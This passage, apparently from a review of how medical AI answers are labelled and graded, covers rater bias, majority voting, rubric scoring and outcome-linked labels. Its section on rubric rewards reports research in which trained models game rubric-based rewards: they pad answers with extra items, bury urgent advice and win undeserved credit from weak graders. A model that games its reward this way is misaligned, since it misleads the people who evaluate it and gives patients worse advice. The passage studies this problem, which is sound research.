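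Raters may instead cling to their first view. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had committed to an initial reading changed only 5 per cent of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found the protection described in its title but includes a warning that a first response can become an anchor. A rater who has written "heart failure, no further tests" might then mark down a model that correctly recommends a clot test. Asking the rater to list findings that do not fit their diagnosis, as in structured reflection, might reduce that risk, but none of these studies tested this step together with an independent first judgment.

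### Majority vote

Several raters can judge the same answer without seeing one another's scores, and the developer can then use the verdict that most of them gave. If each of three raters is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three reviewers judge a case independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. If a misleading phrase lowers each reviewer's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right 35 per cent of the time.

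| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

Majority voting makes the more common verdict win more often, so it lowers accuracy on items that most raters tend to get wrong, even as it raises accuracy on items that most tend to get right. A developer could easily miss the loss because overall accuracy can still rise. If one item in ten contains the misleading phrase, going from one rater to nine raises overall accuracy from 67 to 84 per cent, while accuracy on the affected items falls from 40 to 27 per cent.

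Raters who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors: when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. In this example, the misleading phrase makes every rater more likely to err, so one rater's mistake is evidence that the item contains the phrase. Real raters may be even more alike, because they attended similar medical schools and read the same guidelines. In the extreme case where all raters give the same verdict on every item, a panel of nine costs nine times as much as one rater and is no more accurate.

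Having several physicians judge each case can be expensive. Everett and colleagues offered senior physicians $199 for a one-hour session, and participants completed about 3.6 cases each. At that rate, one physician's judgment of a case costs about $55, and a panel of five would cost about $275 per case. The cases were long and required written reasoning, so rating a short answer would cost less.

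### Pooled diagnoses checked against known answers

The best evidence that combining clinicians' judgments improves accuracy comes from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where clinicians post teaching cases from their practice for others to diagnose. The clinician who posts a case knows the diagnosis from later follow-up, so researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

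Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, analysed 1,572 of these cases. Each person had independently submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. To pool the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place and so on, then added up the points. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

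Individuals diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly. Pooling diagnoses raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points with two people and 17.8 with five. With nine, it rose by 23.0 points to 85.6 per cent. Groups of nine with no specialist in the relevant field reached 85.5 per cent, compared with 66.3 per cent for individual specialists on cases in their own field. Under the strictest scoring, in which each person gave one diagnosis and only the group's top choice counted, groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

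Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, criticised how Barnett and colleagues matched diagnoses. One researcher, who knew the correct answers, had decided which diagnoses matched them. The method also combined different names for the correct diagnosis but not different names for the same wrong one, which split the votes for wrong diagnoses. Kurvers and colleagues used software to match all names to a standard medical vocabulary and repeated the analysis on 1,333 of the cases. Accuracy was lower, partly because the software accepted only exact matches. It still rose from 46 per cent for individuals to 76 per cent for groups of ten, so the benefit of pooling did not depend on the matching method they criticised.

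Pooling clinicians' diagnoses can give the right answer even when most of them are wrong, because their errors may differ. If a breathless patient has a clot and four of ten clinicians say so, while the other six split among pneumonia, asthma, heart failure and panic, the clot still gets the most votes. But if the phrase "known heart failure" leads all six to diagnose heart failure, the vote gives the wrong diagnosis.

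A preference label allows only one wrong choice, so raters who make a mistake all choose the same answer. The Human Dx results may therefore overstate the benefit of using a panel to compare two answers. They suggest that developers would do better to collect each rater's list of diagnoses as well as their preference, although neither study tested this.

Even the groups of nine missed the correct diagnosis in about 14 per cent of cases. Some of those cases may have misled most people in the same way, and others may have involved diseases that few of them knew, but the studies did not separate the two.

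### Weighting raters by their apparent reliability

A simple vote gives careless and careful raters equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model for estimating each clinician's error rates without knowing the true answers. The calculation starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each clinician's error rates by comparing their verdicts with those answers. It then uses the error rates to weight the votes, works out new answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

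For a yes-or-no question where a rater is right with probability *p* whichever answer is true, the weight is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4, so one rater at 90 per cent can outvote five at 60 per cent. A rater who guesses gets no weight. This weighting corrects well for careless raters and for individual raters who are too strict or too lenient.

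The model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so it cannot represent a mistake that most of them share. Suppose five raters decide which of 100 patients need a clot test. Four of them wrongly reject the test for the same 20 patients with known heart failure and are right about the other 80. The fifth is right about all 100. The model would take the four raters' verdicts as the truth, estimate that they never err, and attribute 20 errors to the fifth rater, whose verdicts would then carry less weight.

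A developer can avoid this by estimating reliability from cases with independently known answers. Without them, the model uses agreement as evidence of accuracy, as a majority vote does.

### Discussion and a third opinion

Raters can also discuss an answer before settling on a label, which can correct an oversight that a vote would preserve. If only one of five raters noticed the breathless patient's recent operation, that rater can show the others the line in the notes. In a 2018 study of retinal photographs, Krause and colleagues found that discussions among specialists picked up small signs of diabetic eye disease that majority votes had missed. But discussion helps only if someone has noticed the problem and the others listen. Raters may also defer to a senior or confident colleague, so it is better to record their independent judgments first.

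Many projects save time by reviewing only the items on which raters disagree. Everett and colleagues had their two scorers reconcile a case only if their scores differed by more than two points on a 19-point scale. Other projects send disagreements to a third clinician. If all three are equally accurate, this gives the same result as taking the majority vote of all three on every item, because a third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. With raters who are right 70 per cent of the time, sending only disagreements to the third clinician requires an average of 2.42 judgments per item instead of three.

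Even a perfect adjudicator cannot correct an error that the first two raters share, because items on which they agree are not sent for adjudication. If each rater is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9 per cent of items, so a perfect adjudicator brings accuracy to 91 per cent. If a misleading phrase lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 per cent, both are wrong on 36 per cent of items, and accuracy cannot exceed 64 per cent.

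*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a German test of medical knowledge. Five language models each filled in the missing term in 3,800 medical flashcards. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten rated a core of 200 questions. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600, and the tenth rated any question where at least one answer had no majority. The physicians did not discuss or calibrate their ratings.

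After the first ratings, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers outside the core had no majority, and the tenth physician's ratings settled 2,537 of them. The design needed fewer than 12,000 question reviews, compared with 38,000 if all ten physicians had rated everything. Philipp and colleagues also used the core to measure consistency, and found that a physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine on an average of 88.3 per cent of answers.

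The physicians could see the flashcard's own answer while rating. This probably helped when the flashcard was right, but a wrong or outdated one could have led both raters to the same mistake. The tenth physician would not have seen the question unless another answer to it was in dispute, and even then could not have outvoted two raters who agreed.

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional used more extensive review, with three phases and three or more physicians. As with MedRealMM, reviewers may not notice what a rubric omits. Writing down their own view of the case before opening the rubric could help.

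### When to keep the disagreement

Forcing every item to have one label discards information about how close the vote was. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently someone needs care, took a different approach. Five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 independently assigned each case one of four labels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They could also choose a label between two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable.

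Of the 667 cases the physicians labelled, 450 went into a consensus set for measuring accuracy. The other 217 went into a separate set, which the researchers used to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the physicians' judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas suggested a similar separation for HealthBench.

The consensus set includes cases on which the physicians disagreed. Linzmayer and colleagues squared the difference in level between each pair of physicians and called a case ambiguous if the average exceeded 0.75. If three of five physicians choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and two choose "emergency department now", six of the ten pairs differ by one level and the average is 0.6. The case therefore counts as consensus, with the label "within 24 to 48 hours". A model's answer of "emergency department now" is then marked wrong, although two of the five physicians chose it.

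Another expert opinion did little to settle the most ambiguous cases. A physician who reviewed 20 of them agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six. The physician agreed in ten with GPT-5.4, which had chosen a label after seeing the panel's ratings. A single adjudicator would have given each case a definite label, but one that depended heavily on who the adjudicator was.

Some disagreements are about values, and more evidence about the patient would not resolve them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 25 physicians chose between two medically reasonable recommendations in 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option received more than 70 per cent of the votes. But most of the 12 language models tested almost always gave the same answer when a dilemma was repeated. Training a model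 only on the majority's choice would encourage this uniformity and teach it nothing about the minority's reasons. The psychiatrists' disagreements about chatbot safety present a similar problem, although some were probably about facts.

Keeping individual votes also matters for training, because reducing them to a majority label amplifies an error that most raters share. In the earlier numerical example, 40 per cent of raters preferred the answer with the clot test, and the trained model gave that answer 12 per cent of the time. If the developer reduces each group of five votes to one majority label before training, only 32 per cent of the labels are for the answer with the test. With the same training settings, the model would recommend the test about 2 per cent of the time.

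A developer still needs a definite answer to questions of fact, such as whether the patient had a clot. Disagreement on these questions is useful because it shows where to spend money on further checks. For questions of value, it makes more sense to keep the range of views and reward answers that explain the choice.

### Changing what raters read

Developers can reword case text that they suspect misleads raters. Linzmayer and colleagues did this with 13 cases that mentioned where the patient had gone for care. Phrases such as "presents to the emergency room" might lead physicians to assume a case was urgent, so the researchers replaced them with neutral wording and left the clinical facts unchanged.

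A developer should keep the breathless patient's heart failure in the case because it is a clinical fact, but could vary its position, as in the experiment proposed earlier, so that half the raters read it first and half read it last. Suppose 40 per cent of those who read it first and 70 per cent of those who read it last prefer the answer with the clot test. Overall support would be 55 per cent, enough for a large panel to choose the test in most cases, and the gap between the groups would reveal the error. This works only for errors caused by the order of the text. If the raters all believe that heart failure makes a clot test unnecessary, they will reject the test wherever the heart failure is mentioned.

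## Scoring with structured rubrics

When rewording a case cannot help, a developer can change the question that raters answer. With a rubric, raters judge whether an answer does particular things, such as recommending a clot test, rather than which answer is better overall. This can help even when most raters would not have thought of the test, as long as the rubric's author did.

### How HealthBench computes a score

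HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from the user. For these, 262 physicians developed 48,562 criteria, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). Every criterion has a description and a number of points. The points are positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or a safety risk. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and the model's answer, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain, the score for one conversation is

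points for the criteria met / total positive points available.

An answer that meets a negative criterion loses points, so its score can fall below zero. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The rubric below is an invented example in the same format. Answer A again treats only heart failure, and answer B adds a test for a clot.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
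|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a diuretic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains the build-up of fluid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises daily weighing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names another cause that fits the findings | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends a test for a clot | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Treats heart failure as the only possible cause | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 20** | | **4** | **20** |
| **Score** | | **20%** | **100%** |

In the earlier example, the rubric's author had not thought of a clot and penalised tests that heart failure did not require. Under HealthBench's formula, that rubric would score A at 100 per cent and B at 70 per cent. A grader could apply both rubrics without mistakes and still rank the answers in opposite orders.

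### How a rubric could counter premature closure

A rater who compares whole answers may prefer answer A because it is clear, without thinking of a clot. With the example rubric, the same rater has to decide whether A recommends a test for a clot. It doesn't, and the rater can see this even after settling on heart failure as the diagnosis. The fourth criterion is more general because it makes the rater look for another cause without specifying which.

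Rubrics work in a similar way to the lists of possible diagnoses and structured reflection that helped clinicians in the studies described earlier. Those studies did not involve rating a model's answers, and nobody appears to have tested whether a rubric reduces premature closure in raters, so the benefit is an inference.

A rubric also lets every rater benefit from its author's preparation, because the author can look things up and include points that clinicians often leave out. To calibrate the scoring in *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 of its cases and other physicians scored their answers. On average, the answers met only 34 per cent of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30.

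Some of the missing items may not have been important, because the developers gave every rubric 30 criteria and a good answer may not need to meet them all. The criteria also carry equal weight, so leaving out an urgent test lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor piece of advice. The developers acknowledge that the score therefore does not reflect how serious an error is.

### Yes/no questions and Likert scales

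Clinicians who evaluate language models more often use a Likert scale, such as 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of such evaluations, found that five-point scales were the most common in clinical studies and that checklists were rare. If a rater gives answer A a 4 for completeness, the score doesn't show whether they overlooked the missing clot test or noticed it and considered it minor.

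*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers compared Likert scales with yes/no questions for scoring answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. They broke broad questions into narrower ones, but human raters took too long to answer the full set, so the researchers kept only the questions relevant to each answer.

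Raters agreed significantly more with yes/no questions than with Likert scales, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient. They also took about half as long with a shortened set of these questions. The gain in agreement persisted when a language model selected this set, although its selections matched those of medical experts only 77 per cent of the time.

Another experiment tested whether scores fell when an answer got worse. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, a model wrote one answer using all their health data and a second without key test results. An automated grader using yes/no questions consistently scored the second answer much lower. The difference was smaller and less consistent when the grader used Likert scales.

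*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found that narrow, case-specific criteria gave more reproducible scores than several broad ratings did. However, reproducible scores can still be inaccurate. For example, two raters will readily agree that an answer recommends a diuretic, even if the patient needs more than a diuretic.

The Google experiment showed that yes/no scores can detect a real loss of quality, but specific questions should detect that kind of loss easily. For example, an answer that ignores a patient's cholesterol result will fail a question about cholesterol. The experiment did not test whether the questions covered every diagnosis that mattered.

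Shortening the list could remove the most useful question. The language model that chose the questions was given the answer under evaluation. If that answer discussed only heart failure, the model might have dropped a question about clots as irrelevant. This is a possible weakness of the design that the researchers did not report.

### When the author's view becomes the standard

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rubric can be very consistent without being the only reasonable standard. The researchers tested software that turns recordings of medical visits into notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently chose the best and worst of several notes, then wrote a rubric. A language model used each rubric to score the notes three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if every score for its writer's best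 note was higher than every score for the worst.

When the model scored the same note twice with the same rubric, the median difference was zero. Scores from different clinicians' rubrics agreed much less. In the later experiments, their rankings of ten notes had a Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a value of 0.4 means two rubrics put 70 per cent of pairs of notes in the same order. Part of the disagreement arose because most of the later notes scored close to the maximum, so their scores differed little.

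The acceptance test checks whether a rubric reproduces its author's preference. If the author preferred answer A because they had overlooked a clot, a rubric that ranked A above B would pass. The test can catch unclear criteria, but it can't detect that the author misread the case.

Rubric authors may also share assumptions that do not hold for every patient. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, where emergency numbers, available medicines and some clinical guidelines differ from those the original authors had in mind. They then graded the same model answers with both a simple translation of the rubrics and the adapted version. The verdict changed on 17.7 per cent of the criteria whose wording differed, compared with 7.3 per cent when they repeated the grading.

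The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly similar, so someone looking only at the ranking could have missed the problem. Japanese physicians could find these assumptions because they did not share them. A diagnostic habit common to physicians everywhere would be harder to find this way.

### Errors that the author did not anticipate

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether scores fall when an answer contains a serious mistake. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical tests, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) and omitted steps. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80 per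 cent of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

Many of the altered answers received the same score as the originals. In one example, a hundredfold dose error did not visibly change the score. Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong, and were worse at detecting unexpected additions.

An experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers supports this explanation. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent.

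Adding criteria for known kinds of error improved detection, but an author has to anticipate an error to write a criterion for it. Farrow and colleagues also checked answers against retrieved medical sources, which caught some errors that the rubrics had missed but also raised objections to some of the original answers. For the breathless patient, a source on pulmonary embolism could supply what the author missed, but only if something prompts a search for it.

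### Flaws in the wording and structure of criteria

Even an author who thinks of the right diagnosis can write a criterion that scores answers badly. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models check the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional for such flaws using RIFT, a list of common rubric failures.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 alone | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
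| Rigid or misaligned: too narrow, or measures the wrong thing | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective: uses evaluative words without saying what they require | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Bundled: combines requirements that could be scored separately | 29.6% | 11.3% |

These percentages are rough, because the models disagreed about which criteria were flawed. Individual models labelled between 11.4 and 29.6 per cent of the criteria as bundled. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw, whereas their kappa when grading answers was 0.74 to 0.88. Language models may therefore apply a rubric consistently even when they disagree about whether its criteria are flawed. No clinician checked the flagged criteria, so the true rates are unknown.

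Clearer rubric wording would probably remove only some of the disagreement between raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* finds more disagreement on criteria with vague evaluative wording, but concludes that making criteria more specific helps only slightly and is unlikely to resolve ambiguity in the case itself.

The points attached to a criterion can also be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to less essential requirements. The rubrics came from two collections of professional and computing tasks rather than a medical test, though at least one task concerned cardiac care. A language model simulating experts judged which requirements were essential. Still, the same mistake in the heart failure rubric could make daily weighing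 worth more points than a clot test.

### Splitting bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini tested one flaw by splitting bundled criteria and regrading the same answers. For example, a criterion might give 6 points for ordering at least one of a D-dimer blood test, a CT scan or a leg ultrasound. An answer that includes only the CT scan earns all 6 points. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer earns 2.

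Splitting has the opposite effect on a criterion that requires every item in a list. If an answer must recommend a diuretic, daily weighing and a clot test to earn 6 points, answer A earns 0 points before the split and 4 after it.

As predicted, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered the average score in the affected conversations by about 8 points with one grader and 15.9 with another, while splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 18.9 points. A general change in the grader's strictness would have moved both kinds of score in the same direction.

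Across the whole test, splitting both kinds of criteria lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On another test, MentalHealthBench, splitting mostly raised scores. Over half of its "at least one" criteria were penalties, and an answer that made one of several listed mistakes lost fewer points after the split.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that rubric writers separate the criteria, but they acknowledge that the writer may have intended the bundled version. For the breathless patient, one suitable test may be enough, and splitting the first criterion would penalise a doctor for not ordering all three. Splitting the second would give answer A most of the points despite the missing clot test. Choosing the better structure requires a clinical judgment about whether the items are substitutes or all necessary.

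### Why language models miss omissions

Research on clinical notes suggests that an LLM grader would often fail to notice when an answer leaves out something important that the rubric doesn't mention. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired notes of medical consultations with copies that had one change. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. They measured how often a language model scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half.

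Across eight ways of asking, the models ranked 79 to 94 per cent of the pairs correctly when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact. For omissions, they ranked 50 to 63 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking explicitly about completeness and averaging eight judgments helped only slightly. Physicians may not share this weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues report that in the study of AI-drafted replies to patients described earlier, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

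The researchers suggest that asking the model an open question about what is missing gives it no text to check. They improved detection by having the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 per cent of the intact notes. This is better than chance, but the method still missed most of the omissions.

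A good rubric provides such a list. Graders know exactly what to look for when a criterion is "recommends a test for a clot", but they have to work out what might be missing when it is "considers all important causes". If the findings on clinical notes also apply to medical answers, graders should handle the first criterion much better than the second.

The same method might help authors find gaps in their rubrics. A model could list the diagnoses that fit the patient's findings before reading the rubric, then check whether the rubric covers each one. Asking only whether anything is missing may do little to show an author which gaps are dangerous. In 89 per cent of conversations in Dixit and Hosseini's study, most of the five models agreed that a criterion was missing.

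### Using rubric scores as rewards

Developers can train models directly on physicians' rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The test conversations are new to the model, but the same group of physicians developed the criteria for both sets, so any omission they share will affect both the rewards and the test score.

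Other developers reduce the cost by reusing criteria across many cases. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on reused criteria performed about as well as models trained on rubrics that people wrote for each case. A reusable criterion that rewards considering alternatives could help with many diseases, but a badly chosen one could do harm in every case where it applies.

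Training on rubrics can raise a model's HealthBench score while making its answers worse in other respects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly.

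The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria for that case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

Before training began, the researchers tested what the reward would incentivise by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting the most important recommendation was within the noise.

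The example rubric has the same weakness, although recommending a clot test earns more points than any other item. An answer that never recommends the test but meets all the other positive criteria, including suggesting pneumonia as another possible cause, still earns 12 of the 20 points. A model that struggles to judge when a test is necessary can improve its reward more easily by adding routine advice.

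In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in a different model, even with a capable grader. Three leading language models compared the model's medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

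On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the points in the training rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and 9 per cent concerned verified correctness or things to avoid. In HealthBench, 76 per cent of the points reward inclusion.

Weaker graders gave undeserved credit more often. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models check the criteria that, according to the training grader, a model had newly learned to meet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Common mistakes included giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

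Language models, not clinicians, judged the answers in both studies, and these models might share a bias toward a particular style. However, the fall in the first study appeared on criteria that physicians had written, and the general pattern in medicine was the same with judges from different developers.

### Whether better scoring can prevent the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to faults that the rubrics do not cover. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to adding up points for separate criteria. Its researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. The trained model then scored 34.9 on the physicians' consensus criteria instead of 26.0. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter, without grouping the criteria, raised the score only to 27.1.

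Grouping therefore recovered about a third of the loss. A version that also specified failures such as delaying urgent care reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The way points are added evidently matters, but it explains only part of the decline. The result also complicates Dixit and Hosseini's advice to split bundled criteria, because a model can more easily offset a serious omission with minor additions when points are separate.

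Another remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out randomly chosen criteria during training. Neither this method nor grouping can add a criterion that the rubric's author never wrote.

A developer can look for such gaps by having clinicians who have not seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. The clinicians may notice that the trained model has become long-winded or has stopped giving important advice, but they won't notice missing advice that they would have left out themselves.

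## Labels tied to confirmed diagnoses and patient outcomes

To find an omission common to the whole profession, a developer needs evidence other than clinicians' opinions. An outcome-linked label records what a confirming test found or what later happened to the patient. If the breathless patient turns out to have a clot, an answer that ruled one out was wrong, no matter how many raters preferred it.

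### Three kinds of outcome-linked label

A confirmed diagnosis comes from a biopsy, scan, autopsy or other test that can establish what disease the patient had. It can reveal that a clinician anchored on a wrong diagnosis, such as heart failure, or stopped considering alternatives too early, but only if someone ordered the test anyway. It still depends partly on opinion, because a radiologist has to interpret the scan and a pathologist the biopsy.

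Finding a disease doesn't always help the patient. Kaul and Khurshid point out that randomised trials found screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer less worthwhile than expected. A colonoscopy that finds more polyps isn't necessarily better, since some polyps grow too slowly ever to cause harm. A model rewarded only for confirmed diagnoses could learn to search for disease that is better left undetected.

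Later events include death, readmission to hospital and a missed disease that another doctor finds at follow-up. They can reveal a missed clot even if the first physician never ordered a scan, so they are especially useful for detecting premature closure. But they have many possible causes. A patient with heart failure may return to hospital because of a clot, because of pneumonia or because they stopped taking their diuretic. Later events also rarely reveal unnecessary testing, since a needless scan seldom leads to anything that appears in the records.

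A treatment's effect is the difference between patients' outcomes with it and what their outcomes would have been without it. Researchers usually estimate this with a randomised trial. This estimate can expose an error that a confirmed diagnosis would miss, such as choosing an ineffective treatment after a correct diagnosis, even if every clinician believes the treatment works.

None of these labels shows whether the physician anchored, stopped too early, or reasoned well and was unlucky.

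The developer must also choose which recorded variable will represent the disease. Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, treat this as a question about data, not physiology. For a heart attack, they ask whether an algorithm should predict troponin, a protein that appears in the blood when heart muscle dies, or a particular change on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The two can lead to different labels for the same patient.

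### The selective labels problem

Hospital records usually contain a confirmed diagnosis only if someone looked for the disease. If the test makes no mistakes,

recorded disease rate = true disease rate × chance that a patient with the disease has the test.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 breathless patients with heart failure, including 20 with an embolism. The triage notes mention heart failure for only one group.

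| | Notes don't mention heart failure | Notes mention heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an embolism | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that they have the test | 80% | 50% |
| Embolisms found | 16 | 10 |
| Recorded rate | 1.6% | 1.0% |

A model trained on these records would learn that a mention of heart failure lowers the risk of an embolism by more than a third, although it makes no difference to the actual risk. The physicians' anchoring error has entered the labels even though each label comes from a scan rather than an opinion. In the veterans' records that Ly and colleagues studied, labels based on diagnoses made during the emergency visit could have carried the same error, making the risk appear about two-thirds lower when the note mentioned heart failure.

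The error could also grow if physicians trusted the model and reduced testing in proportion to the recorded risk. In the group whose notes mention heart failure, the chance that a patient with an embolism would be tested would fall from 50 to about 31 per cent. The next 1,000 patients in that group would produce about six recorded embolisms instead of ten, and a model trained on the new records would rate the risk even lower.

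Training only on patients who had the test creates a different problem. Suppose physicians tested 120 patients in the group without the mention and 75 in the group with it. In each group, about 13 per cent of the tests would find an embolism, so the model would correctly learn that the note makes no difference. But it would greatly overestimate the risk for untested patients, of whom only 0.5 per cent in one group and 1.1 per cent in the other have an embolism. Physicians choose whom to test partly from things the records omit, such as how ill the patient looks.

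### Finding the missed cases

One remedy is to count an embolism if any doctor finds it within a set period, such as 30 days. If doctors find three of the four missed embolisms in one group and eight of the ten in the other during that period, the totals rise from 16 to 19 and from 10 to 18, which removes most of the false difference.

As in the study of veterans, this assumes that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it, and that later doctors don't repeat the original mistake. If the patient's chart still emphasises heart failure, they may overlook the clot too. Extending the period would catch more missed clots but also more new ones, and one hospital's records would still leave out care that patients received elsewhere.

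Another remedy compares physicians who test often with those who test rarely. If patients are assigned to physicians at random, both groups of physicians should see patients with the same average risk. Suppose that among patients whose notes mention heart failure, physicians who test often find 18 embolisms per 1,000 patients and those who test rarely find eight. This suggests that the physicians who test rarely miss at least ten per 1,000.

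This works only if patients are assigned to physicians almost at random. To learn whether more testing improves health, researchers also have to assume that patients of physicians who test more don't fare differently for some other reason, such as better treatment. The comparison provides no information about patients whom no physician would test. If all physicians made the same error to the same degree, there would be no variation to learn from.

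A hospital could avoid these assumptions by testing a random sample of patients, but this would expose some very low-risk patients to radiation and false alarms.

### Physicians' errors in testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used follow-up and variation in testing to find out whether physicians test the right patients for a heart attack. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm, not a language model, to predict from 16,405 recorded characteristics whether a test would lead to treatment for a blocked artery.

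The researchers checked the algorithm's predictions where they conflicted with physicians' decisions. In the held-out data, physicians had found 266 patients with positive tests. The predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find another 2,738, which the researchers considered implausible. Physicians had seen ECGs that were not in the algorithm's data. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of those patients. The physicians therefore had good reasons for leaving many of the apparently high-risk patients untested.

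The researchers then used the algorithm only to identify groups of patients in which physicians might have made mistakes, and checked those patients' outcomes. They found both overtesting and undertesting. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved, compared with the $150,000 commonly considered acceptable. Among untested patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6 per cent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2 per cent. This group included only 0.15 per cent of untested patients, but the next-highest-risk group was five times as large and had a rate of 6.8 per cent.

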